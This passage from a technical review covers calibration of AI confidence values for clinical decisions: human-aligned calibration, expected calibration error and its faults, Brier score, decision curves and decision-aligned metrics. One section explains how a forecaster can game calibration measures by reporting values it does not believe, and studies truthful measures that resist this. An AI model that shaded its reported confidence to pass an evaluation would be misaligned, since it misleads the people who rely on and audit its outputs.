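where each gain is relative to the wrong decision for that patient. With one point per correct decision, the limit is 2.5α. An α of 0.02 would cost at most 20 points over 400 patients. For the example, where the largest drop is 0.60, the formula gives a limit of 1.5 points per patient, although nobody can lose more than one. The actual loss is 0.1. The bound is therefore informative only for models that are already close to aligned. It also promises only that a good monotone policy exists, and leaves the doctor to find it.

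Developers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, using the levels of the doctor's confidence, H, as the groups. If a value of 0.70 means a 70% frequency at every level of H, then raising H alone leaves the frequency unchanged, and raising the value raises it. If each frequency may differ from the stated value by up to α/2, two frequencies can be out of order by at most α.

In the example, the multicalibrated model would give 0.70 and 0.25 to the two low-confidence groups and 0.10 and 0.95 to the two high-confidence groups. A doctor who treated everyone above 0.5 would then earn the full 330 points.

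To do this, the system has to ask for the doctor's opinion before it shows a value, and it needs past cases with recorded opinions. The simplest method splits these cases by level of H and recalibrates each part separately. It needs more data when there are more levels or when one level is rare, and roughly four times as much when the tolerance is halved. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that an algorithm built for alignment alone would need less data, since alignment doesn't require multicalibration.

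Human-aligned calibration combines alignment with calibration, and its goal is confidence values that are "both useful and interpretable". By Torabian and Urner's standard, the values are still not interpretable, because the doctor can't tell who else received the same value. Building the doctor's opinion into the value may make this even harder. Two doctors who disagree about a lesion with a regular border would see 0.70 and 0.10 for the same photograph.

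### Alignment in recorded decisions

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for reversals in an existing dataset of 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. The participants judged the period of a painting, whether a text was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence.

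On average, participants raised their confidence more when the AI's confidence was higher, whatever they had thought at first. This supports the assumption that people use such values monotonically. Alignment varied between tasks. The city task had one reversal, while in the income task the probability fell by as much as 0.30 where it should have risen.

In all four tasks, participants' judgments discriminated better after the advice than before it. They discriminated better than the AI's own confidence values only in the city task, which was the best aligned. That fits the theory, but the sizes of the shortfalls in the other tasks don't. In the income task, the worst aligned, participants scored 79.9% on the discrimination measure and the AI scored 80.0%. The paintings task was better aligned, with a largest reversal of only 0.06, yet participants scored 82.0% against the AI's 86.7%. Corvelo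 Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution because the tasks differ in many ways besides alignment. They later varied alignment within a single task, a card game, in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025).

### Learning when to trust the value

A doctor who sees enough patients might discover the odd pattern in the four-cell example without help. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) work out the regret from this kind of learning, meaning the total value lost over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

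Let |H| be the number of levels of the doctor's confidence and |B| the number of values the model can give. For any way the doctor might learn, there is a situation in which expected regret grows at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × T). Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps expected regret within a constant multiple of √(|H| × T × log T). Switching from a model with 10 possible values to one with 1,000 multiplies the first bound by ten and leaves the second unchanged.

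Alignment helps because the best policy then has one cut-off for each level of H, and the doctor should treat whenever the model's value is above it. Every patient's outcome is evidence about every possible cut-off at that level. Without alignment, the doctor has to learn about each combination of values separately and can't use outcomes for patients at 0.6 to learn about patients at 0.7.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested whether imperfect alignment would spoil this advantage by running learning algorithms through the recorded cases from the card game and the four earlier tasks, in 100 random orders. None of the datasets was perfectly aligned, but algorithms that looked for cut-offs still had less regret than one that treated each combination separately, except in the income task. In that task, the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence, so cut-offs were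 the wrong kind of rule.

The learners in this test were programs that remembered every case, and a doctor may learn more slowly or look for different patterns. The mathematics also relies on the doctor always finding out whether the patient was ill. This is realistic when a doctor starts antibiotics while waiting for a laboratory culture, but less so for skin lesions, because a doctor who sends a patient home without a biopsy may never hear whether the lesion was malignant. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave that harder case open, along with the case of a model whose alignment changes over time.

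### When the doctor's own confidence changes

Alignment can change even if the model stays the same, because it also depends on the doctor's confidence, H. The theory assumes that the doctor forms H independently of the model's value. In practice, the values a doctor saw for earlier patients can influence H for the next one.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to guess incomes from census data. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. In the middle stage they stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each case, yet their average confidence still moved towards the AI's average of 80%. It remained closer to that figure in the last stage than it had been in the first. Their accuracy, about 64% overall, did not change significantly, so a given level of confidence no longer corresponded to the same accuracy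 as before. Feedback seems to protect against this, because the shift that remained in the last stage was not statistically significant among participants who learned after each case whether they had been right.

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy warranted. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, more than 80% of which were at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and a third saw only the AI's labels. When participants later worked without the AI, the first group's calibration error (the average squared gap between confidence and frequency) had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups had not improved. Most participants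 had started out far too certain, and the recalibrated probabilities gave them no reason to become less certain.

The first group did not learn which cells were hard to classify, and its members seem to have become less certain about all of them. A uniform change like this does not harm alignment if the model ignores H, because the definition uses only the order of the doctor's confidence levels. But it can do a lot of harm to a model that takes H as an input. Suppose the multicalibrated model from the example gives 0.70 to a lesion with a regular border when the doctor's confidence is low and 0.10 when it is high. The doctor becomes more cautious and reports low confidence for half of the 100 patients who would have received 0.10. Those 50 patients now receive 0.70, although only about 5 of them have a malignant lesion. Of the 150 patients now at 0.70, 75 (50%) have a malignant lesion.

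A doctor can also misreport. With this model, a doctor who wants to justify a biopsy of a lesion with a regular border can raise the value from 0.10 to 0.70 by entering "low" instead of "high". Honest reports can be unreliable too. Some participants in the white-cell experiment spread their answers almost evenly over the scale, while others used only a few values close to certainty. When doctors differ this much, "high confidence" means something different for each of them, and a model calibrated at that level on their pooled records may be badly calibrated for every one of them. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that noisy reports can distort both the check for alignment and the correction. A hospital using such a model would need to keep collecting doctors' opinions and patients' outcomes, ideally for each doctor separately, and recalibrate whenever the relation between them changed.

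## Measuring calibration from data

To find out whether a model needs recalibrating, a hospital has to compare the model's confidence values with recorded outcomes. Torabian and Urner note that there is no straightforward way to do this one case at a time, because calibration is a property of whole cells. The hospital must therefore group cases into cells and compare the confidence values in each cell with how often the outcome occurred.

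### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 skin lesions and assigns a confidence value to each diagnosis. It assigns 0.9 to 60 diagnoses, and biopsies confirm 48 of them (80%). It assigns 0.6 to the other 40, and biopsies confirm 26 (65%).

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis against observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 lies below the diagonal, at 0.80, so the model is overconfident there. The point for 0.6 lies slightly above it, at 0.65. Many models give almost every case a different value, so analysts usually sort the cases into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plot each bin's average confidence against its observed frequency.

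The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, take the gap between average confidence and observed frequency, ignoring its sign. Multiply the gap by the bin's share of all cases, and add up the results:

ECE = (60/100) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (40/100) × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Brier's original version doubles the score). A correct diagnosis at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The squared differences for the 100 lesions add up to 19.4, so the score is 0.194.

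This score has three components:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.007 − 0.0054 + 0.1924.

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the diagram, 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05². A low value is good, despite what the name suggests. Reliability measures how much of the penalty recalibration could remove.

Resolution measures how far the group frequencies (80% and 65%) lie from the overall frequency of 74%. Here it is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09², and higher is better. It shows whether the confidence value separates cases at all, and recalibration cannot increase it.

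Uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26. It depends only on how often the diagnoses are right overall, and is largest when that frequency is 50%. A constant forecast of the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 for a disease that affects half of all patients and about 0.01 for one that affects 1%, so Brier scores from hospitals with different base rates are not comparable.

Log loss, another common penalty, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9, 4.61 at 0.99 and infinite at 1, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Log loss therefore suits settings where a confident mistake is disastrous, but a few cases can dominate the average.

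The table compares the model with two alternatives, both of which use frequencies that nobody would know before the biopsies.

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (the model) | 0.08 | 0.0070 | 0.0054 | 0.1940 | 0.588 |
| 0.74 and 0.74 (the overall frequency) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.573 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 (the model, recalibrated) | 0 | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.1870 | 0.559 |

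The original model does slightly worse than a constant prediction on both penalties, because its miscalibration raises them more than its ability to separate cases lowers them. After recalibration, it does better than the constant. The ECE is zero for both the constant and the recalibrated model, so it does not distinguish between them.

### Known faults of the ECE and their repairs

The best-known fault of the ECE is that a model can get a perfect score by always predicting the base rate. The ECE is therefore not strictly proper, although *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists it as such. With a strictly proper score, only the true probabilities get the best expected score. Changing the bins cannot fix this fault, so the ECE needs to be reported with a measure of resolution or discrimination.

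The choice of bins can also determine the ECE. Suppose 50 malignant lesions all receive a confidence of 0.51 and 50 benign ones all receive 0.49. Ten bins of equal width have a boundary at 0.50 that separates the two groups, so the ECE is 0.49. With eleven bins, all 100 lesions fall into the middle one, where average confidence and observed frequency are both 0.50, so the ECE is 0. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that such jumps matter in practice. A developer who finds a large ECE cannot tell whether the model is badly calibrated or whether a tiny change to its values would make it perfectly calibrated.

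Equal-width binning also leaves some bins almost empty when a model gives mostly high values. Equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of cases, avoid this. On synthetic data in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), the ordinary ECE varied by up to 0.02 as the number of bins went from 5 to 50, while an adaptive version stayed stable. Another method, ECE-sweep, chooses the number of bins from the data. As described in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), it uses as many bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. Neither method removes the jump in the example above.

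Chance makes the ECE too high in small samples. Even if 0.9 and 0.6 were correct, the observed frequencies would rarely match them exactly, and a mismatch in either direction adds to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model with these values would have an average ECE of 0.043 on 100 cases, and an ECE of 0.08 or more in about one sample in ten. The observed 0.08 is therefore only weak evidence of miscalibration. More bins make the problem worse because each one holds fewer cases. With ten equal-mass bins and confidence values near 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 0.11 on 100 cases, 0.037 on 1,000 and 0.012 on 10,000. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a squared version of the error, that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

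Debiased estimators subtract the part of the gap expected from chance. In a group of n cases with observed frequency q, chance adds about q(1 − q)/(n − 1) to the squared gap. Subtracting this for both groups of lesions lowers the reliability component from 0.007 to 0.003. The correction needs enough cases in every bin, so *h-calibration* (2025) applies it to equal-mass bins but not equal-width ones.

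*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 100 patients receive a confidence of 0.62 and 55 of them are ill, while another 100 receive 0.68 and 75 are ill. A bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has an average confidence of 0.65, and 65% of its patients are ill, so its gap is zero even though every value in it is off by 0.07. A kernel-smoothed curve avoids fixed bins by estimating the frequency at each confidence value from all the cases, giving more weight to those with similar values. The analyst still has to decide how quickly the weight falls with distance, and a very smooth curve would hide the same errors.

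The CORP reliability diagram removes that choice by using isotonic regression, which fits the never-decreasing step function described in the discussion of recalibration. The data determine where the steps lie. In this example it would separate the two groups, because the frequency rises from 55% to 75%. If the frequency fell from 75% to 55% instead, it would merge the groups and hide the error, because isotonic regression assumes that the frequency never falls as the confidence value rises.

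The ECE is an average, so it can hide a large error that affects few people. If 2% of patients receive values that are wrong by 0.50 and everyone else's are right, the ECE is only 0.01. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.50 in this example and 0.10 for the 100 lesions. It is even more sensitive to chance than the ECE, because the largest gap often comes from the bin with the fewest cases. Neither measure shows whether values are too high or too low. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes a set of indices that measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

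When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the usual ECE measures calibration only for the most probable one, so errors in the other probabilities do not affect it. Classwise ECE measures calibration for each diagnosis separately and averages the results. That average can hide poor calibration for one diagnosis when the others are well calibrated.

Canonical calibration is the strict standard that covers the model's whole list of probabilities, and there are too many possible lists to sort into bins. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a recalibration function and uses it to estimate the error. To estimate the total absolute gap, the function only has to show correctly whether each probability is too high or too low, not give the correct frequencies. This is easier but still requires data.

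### Distance to calibration

To explain the jumps in the ECE, Gopalan and Hu start from another definition of it. An auditor assigns each confidence value a weight between −1 and 1. For each case, the auditor subtracts the confidence from the outcome and multiplies the difference by the weight for that confidence value, then averages the results over all cases. The ECE is the highest average that any choice of weights can produce. For the 100 lesions, the best weights are −1 for 0.9 and +1 for 0.6, which give 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08.

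Smooth calibration error also requires the weights for two confidence values to differ by no more than the values do. Since 0.9 and 0.6 are 0.3 apart, the auditor's best weights are now −1 and −0.7, and the error is 0.06 − 0.014 = 0.046. For the lesions at 0.49 and 0.51, the weights can differ by only 0.02, so the error is about 0.005 instead of 0.49. Small changes to a model's confidence values can therefore no longer change the error much. Kernel calibration error is defined the same way, but with a different family of weights.

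*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok et al., 2022) justifies this approach. It defines a model's distance to calibration as the average absolute difference between its values and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. For the lesions at 0.49 and 0.51, the distance is at most 0.01, because moving every value to 0.50 would make the model perfectly calibrated.

Ordinary test data are not enough to compute a model's distance from the nearest calibrated model. The distance depends on which cases the calibrated model would group together, and the data contain only confidence values and outcomes. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) reports that such data cannot determine the distance to better than a quadratic factor, so distances of roughly 0.01 and 0.1 can be indistinguishable. Smooth calibration error is essentially the best approximation available,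 because it is within a constant factor of a lower limit on the distance.

Gopalan and Hu list four things a good measure should do: keep the guarantees that calibration gives decision-makers, be easy to estimate, change little when the model's values change little, and extend to many classes. They credit the ECE with only the first and smooth calibration error with the first three, and no known measure does all four.

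### How a forecaster can game a measure

A company whose model has to pass a calibration test has a reason to report values that will pass, even if they differ from the values it believes. Without knowing the outcomes, the company can replace every value with the average of all its values, which is 0.78 for the 100 lesions. The ECE then falls from 0.08 to 0.04, but the doctor can no longer use the values to distinguish one patient from another. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that this substitution never increases the ECE, smooth calibration error or distance to calibration, whatever the outcomes are.

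A forecaster using this trick can even get a lower ECE than an honest forecaster who knows every patient's true probability. Suppose these probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, as in the earlier example from Bairaktari and colleagues. Each patient is then alone in a cell with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so the honest forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time gets an ECE close to zero in a large sample.

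A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), which introduced the idea, points out that a measure that is always zero would be truthful but useless. A measure must also approach zero for calibrated models as the sample grows, and stay away from zero for miscalibrated ones. The Brier score is truthful but need not approach zero for a calibrated model, and the recalibrated model in the table still scores 0.187.

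Hartline and colleagues found a measure that meets all these conditions when the forecaster makes every prediction before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. To compute their averaged two-bin error:

1. Draw a boundary at random between 0 and 1, which splits the cases into two bins.
2. In each bin, add up confidence minus outcome over all cases, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of cases.
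4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

For the 100 lesions, the totals are +6 at 0.9 and −2 at 0.6. A random boundary has a 30% chance of falling between 0.6 and 0.9, which puts the two groups in separate bins and gives 6² + (−2)² = 40. Any other boundary puts all the lesions in one bin and gives (6 − 2)² = 16. The average is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 16 = 23.2, and dividing by 100² gives 0.0023.

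A forecaster can't game this measure, because its expected error has two parts. The first is the error measured against the true probabilities, which is zero for an honest forecaster, and the second comes from chance and is the same whatever the forecaster says. But with the ECE, a forecaster can shrink the part due to chance by giving many cases the same value. By the same reasoning, the binned error is also truthful if the analyst uses equal-mass bins, squares the gaps and breaks ties at random.

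Weather forecasters learn each outcome before they make the next forecast, which gives them more opportunity to lower their measured calibration error by forecasting dishonestly. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with 300 days. Rain is a coin flip on the first 100 days, impossible on the next 100 and certain on the last 100, and the forecaster knows this. Suppose it rains on 54 of the first 100 days. An honest forecaster gets an ECE of 0.013. A strategic one also forecasts 0.5 on eight of the days that are sure to be dry. Rain has then followed exactly 54 of 108 forecasts of 0.5, so the ECE is zero.

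Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure that separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can be exactly truthful in this setting. They also construct measures under which honesty is very nearly the best strategy. A simpler safeguard is to judge competing forecasters by the Brier score or log loss, which reward honesty in every round, and to use calibration measures for diagnosis.

### Intercept, slope and smoothed curve

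Medical statisticians have their own tools, which show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate them on ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in one test, 434 had a malignant tumour, but ADNEX's probabilities added up to about 353 expected cases. The ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.23, so the model underestimated risk on average.

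The calibration intercept and slope come from fitting the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the model's value.

To get the intercept, analysts fix b at 1 and estimate a. The target is 0. A positive intercept means the values are too low on average, and a negative one means they are too high. To get the slope, analysts estimate both a and b, and the target for b is 1. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its values were too low on average but had about the right spread.

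A slope below 1 means the values are too extreme: too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. With a slope of 0.63 and a = 0 in the same fit, a stated 0.90 corresponds to a frequency of about 80%, and a stated 0.10 to about 20%. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. For the 100 lesions, counting "the diagnosis is right" as the event, the intercept is −0.25 and the slope is 0.43. The meaning of a slope below 1 is easy to get backwards, and a table in the supplement to Van Calster and colleagues' guidance has it backwards.

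A model's predicted risks can be both too high on average and too extreme. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for predicting blocked coronary arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In Innsbruck, its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its calibration slope was 0.63. The intercept alone means that a patient given a risk of 0.50 should have received about 0.26.

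The slope measures only the spread of the values. A model that adds 1 to every patient's log-odds has a slope of exactly 1 but is badly calibrated. In an abstract for *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, Stevens and Poppe report that 30 of 40 papers using the slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Even with a good intercept and slope, the values can be wrong in parts of the range, because errors in the middle can offset errors at the ends.

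Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance recommends a calibration plot, preferably a smoothed curve with confidence intervals. It lists the intercept, slope and ECE as acceptable but not essential. The ADNEX model had an ECE of 0.091 and an integrated calibration index (the average gap from its smoothed curve) of 0.094, but only the curve showed that the model underestimated risk across almost the whole range. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedics, is less strict and accepts the Brier score, slope and intercept as an alternative to the plot.

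Van Calster and colleagues advise in both papers against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk and tests whether the gaps between predicted and observed event rates could be due to chance. A badly calibrated model can pass in a small study, and a model with trivial errors can fail in a very large one. The p-value also doesn't show the size or direction of the errors.

### How many cases a trustworthy estimate needs

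A hundred cases are too few for a reliable calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. Each study had 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. The model was perfectly calibrated in the simulation, but at a predicted risk of 0.9, the curves showed observed risks from about 0.6 to 1, and for predictions below 0.05, from about 0 to 0.3.

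Common rules of thumb are to have at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate the calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a study needs about 10,000 patients to include 200 who have it. Riley and colleagues regard these rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the model's values are distributed. They recommend calculating the sample size for each study from the expected event rate, the model's expected discrimination and calibration, the distribution of its values and the precision required. Their free software, pmvalsampsize, does the calculation.

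A doctor who cares about one particular confidence value needs enough cases near it to check its calibration. To estimate a frequency of about 70% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 320 such cases. Checking ten confidence values this way takes about 3,000 cases, and checking them separately for each hospital or age group takes about 3,000 cases per hospital or age group.

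A reliability diagram should show how uncertain each point is. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 68% to 88% for the 48 correct diagnoses out of 60, and from 50% to 78% for the 26 out of 40. The data therefore suggest overconfidence at 0.9 but are compatible with perfect calibration at 0.6. *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification of lumbar disc herniation*, a small study, gives the size and Wilson interval of each of the five groups in its diagram and includes a shaded band around the fitted curve. The band comes from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the study's own patients and redoing the calculation on each.

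Bootstrapping works less well for the ECE itself. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its ECE was 0.017, but the 95% bootstrap interval ran from 0.019 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate. The likely reason is the same bias that affects small samples. Each bootstrap sample repeats some patients and omits others, which adds noise to the frequencies and makes the gaps larger on average. To check whether an ECE could be due to chance, an analyst can instead simulate outcomes from the model's confidence values, assuming they are all correct, and see how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the observed one.

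## Measuring whether confidence values help decisions

A model with a worse calibration score can lead to much better decisions. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have. It considers a miss nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so it treats every patient whose confidence value is at least 0.10. A constant model gives everyone 0.10. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the clinic treats all 1,000 patients, causing 900 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the total is 900. A two-level model gives 0.50 to 280 patients, of whom 80 are ill, and 0.01 to the other 720, of whom 20 are ill. Neither value matches the rate of illness in its group, and the ECE is 0.073. With this model, the clinic has 200 false alarms and 20 misses, which reduces the total harm to 200 + (9 × 20) = 380.

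### Scoring rules as averages of decision costs

The Brier score is more closely tied to decision losses than the ECE is. Let c be a user's treatment threshold, and scale the losses so that a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c. Suppose an ill patient receives a confidence value of 0.70. Users with a threshold below 0.70 treat the patient and lose nothing. Users with a higher threshold don't treat the patient, and each loses 1 − c. The average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 0.3²/2 = 0.045, half the Brier penalty of 0.09. The same calculation works for other values and for healthy patients, so the Brier score is twice the average decision loss when all thresholds count equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to a 1966 paper.

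Log loss also averages the losses from decisions made at different thresholds, but it weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Accuracy measures decisions only at a threshold of 0.5, where false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

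An average over all thresholds can hide a large difference at the thresholds that clinics use. The Brier scores of the two-level model (0.0897) and the constant one (0.0900) are nearly equal because the two-level model leads to better decisions at thresholds between about 0.03 and 0.29 but worse ones at some thresholds outside that range. Critics of the Brier score had objected that it includes cost ratios no clinician would find plausible, so Flores and colleagues propose a bounded version that averages only over a plausible range. For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20, the average cost per patient is 0.043 with the two-level model and 0.079 with the constant one.

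### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often measure the value of a model's decisions by net benefit. For n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. With 80 true positives and 200 false positives among 1,000 patients, the two-level model has a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.20/9 = 0.058. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0, and treating nobody also has a net benefit of 0. Using the model on these 1,000 patients is therefore worth as much as treating 58 ill patients and no healthy ones.

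Where treating everyone is the usual practice, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends counting the unnecessary treatments avoided. The two-level model spares 700 healthy patients from treatment but misses 20 cases. Subtracting nine for each missed case leaves a net 520 unnecessary treatments avoided.

A decision curve shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. The table gives four points on the curve for the two-level model, before and after recalibrating its confidence values to the observed frequencies of 0.286 and 0.028. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

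| Threshold | Treat everyone | Two-level model | Two-level model, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 40% | −0.500 | −0.053 | 0 |

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats treating nobody exactly when the frequency of illness among the patients it selects for treatment is above the threshold. It beats treating everyone exactly when the frequency of illness among the remaining patients is below the threshold. At a threshold of 40%, the original model does harm because the clinic treats 280 patients whose actual risk is 28.6%. At 2%, the clinic leaves 720 patients untreated although their risk is 2.8%.

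The last column is an example of the "upper envelope", the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) recommends plotting. It also warns against averaging net benefit across thresholds without special weights. Weights are needed because, in Flores and colleagues' formula, net benefit is the base rate minus (decision cost)/(1 − t), so the same cost reduces net benefit more at a higher threshold t.

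Good discrimination doesn't guarantee a positive net benefit. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy. Van Calster and colleagues therefore reject the use of a discrimination cutoff to decide whether a model is useful. They recommend reporting net benefit alongside discrimination, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. The risk thresholds used to calculate net benefit should come from medical judgment. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

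Researchers disagree about whether decision curves need confidence intervals. Hoessly recommends them because observed net benefit varies by chance. Vickers and colleagues reply that a decision-maker should choose the option with the best expected result even if the difference isn't statistically significant, just as a commuter should take the bus route with the shorter average time. That is reasonable when both options are ready to use and cost the same. A hospital deciding whether to buy and install a new model has more reason to ask whether a small study could have overstated the benefit. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help show whether more research is needed.

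### Which metrics rank models by their usefulness

People who compare models on public datasets rarely know what decisions the models will support, so they need a metric that ranks models correctly for a range of possible users. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen et al., 2026) calls a metric decision-aligned for a family of decisions if, under some fixed weighting of the possible costs, it always ranks models in the same order as their average decision cost. For yes-or-no decisions, the Brier score, log loss and accuracy all qualify, with the weights described above.

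The ECE cannot qualify, whatever the weights. Suppose two patients fall into a bin that runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and only the first is ill. Raising the first patient's value from 0.45 to 0.55 can only improve decisions, because users with thresholds between those values will now treat someone who is ill. The second patient's value makes no difference to this improvement, but it determines what happens to the ECE:

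- If the second patient has 0.45, the bin's average rises from 0.45 to 0.50, which matches the observed frequency, and the ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.
- If the second patient has 0.55, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.05.

The total loss from yes-or-no decisions is a sum over patients, so changing one patient's confidence value changes the total by the same amount whatever values the other patients have. In the expected calibration error (ECE), the effect of that change depends on the other patients' values, so no weighting of decision losses can reproduce the ECE. The same is true of maximum calibration error and measures based on ranking.

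Schneider and colleagues also criticise the metrics that do qualify, calling their built-in weights "pathological". Equal weights leave out what people know about how harmful each mistake is, log loss gives extra weight to situations in which one of the two mistakes is almost harmless, and accuracy counts both as equally harmful. Flores and colleagues are less critical and recommend the Brier score and log loss when the threshold is uncertain. The disagreement matters least when a developer knows roughly how harmful each mistake will be, because both groups would then use that knowledge.

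Schneider and colleagues' alternative, the prior-weighted utility metric, requires the developer to choose a type of decision and assign a weight to each cost ratio. Their default for yes-or-no decisions gives the most weight to thresholds near 0.10. About 90% of the weight falls between thresholds of 0.03 and 0.36, where a miss is 29 to 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The resulting metric is a proper scoring rule.

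To test it, they trained ten kinds of classifier on each of five public datasets, then ranked the classifiers by each metric and by the quality of the resulting decisions. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows the median over 100 repetitions for yes-or-no decisions.

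| Dataset | ECE | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Radar signals (ionosphere) | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The new metric had an advantage, because the thresholds for the test decisions came from the same distribution as its weights. It remained among the best metrics when Schneider and colleagues moved the most common threshold as far as 0.90. The Brier score and log loss did nearly as well, so the table is stronger evidence against choosing models by their ECE than against using ordinary scoring rules.

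Results were less consistent when the task was to select a few cases, such as the patients at highest risk. Only the selected cases matter in this task, and none of the standard metrics is aligned with it. The prior-weighted metric designed for this task reproduced the ranking perfectly on the mushroom data, but its tau was only 0.09 on the sonar data and −0.11 on the radar data.

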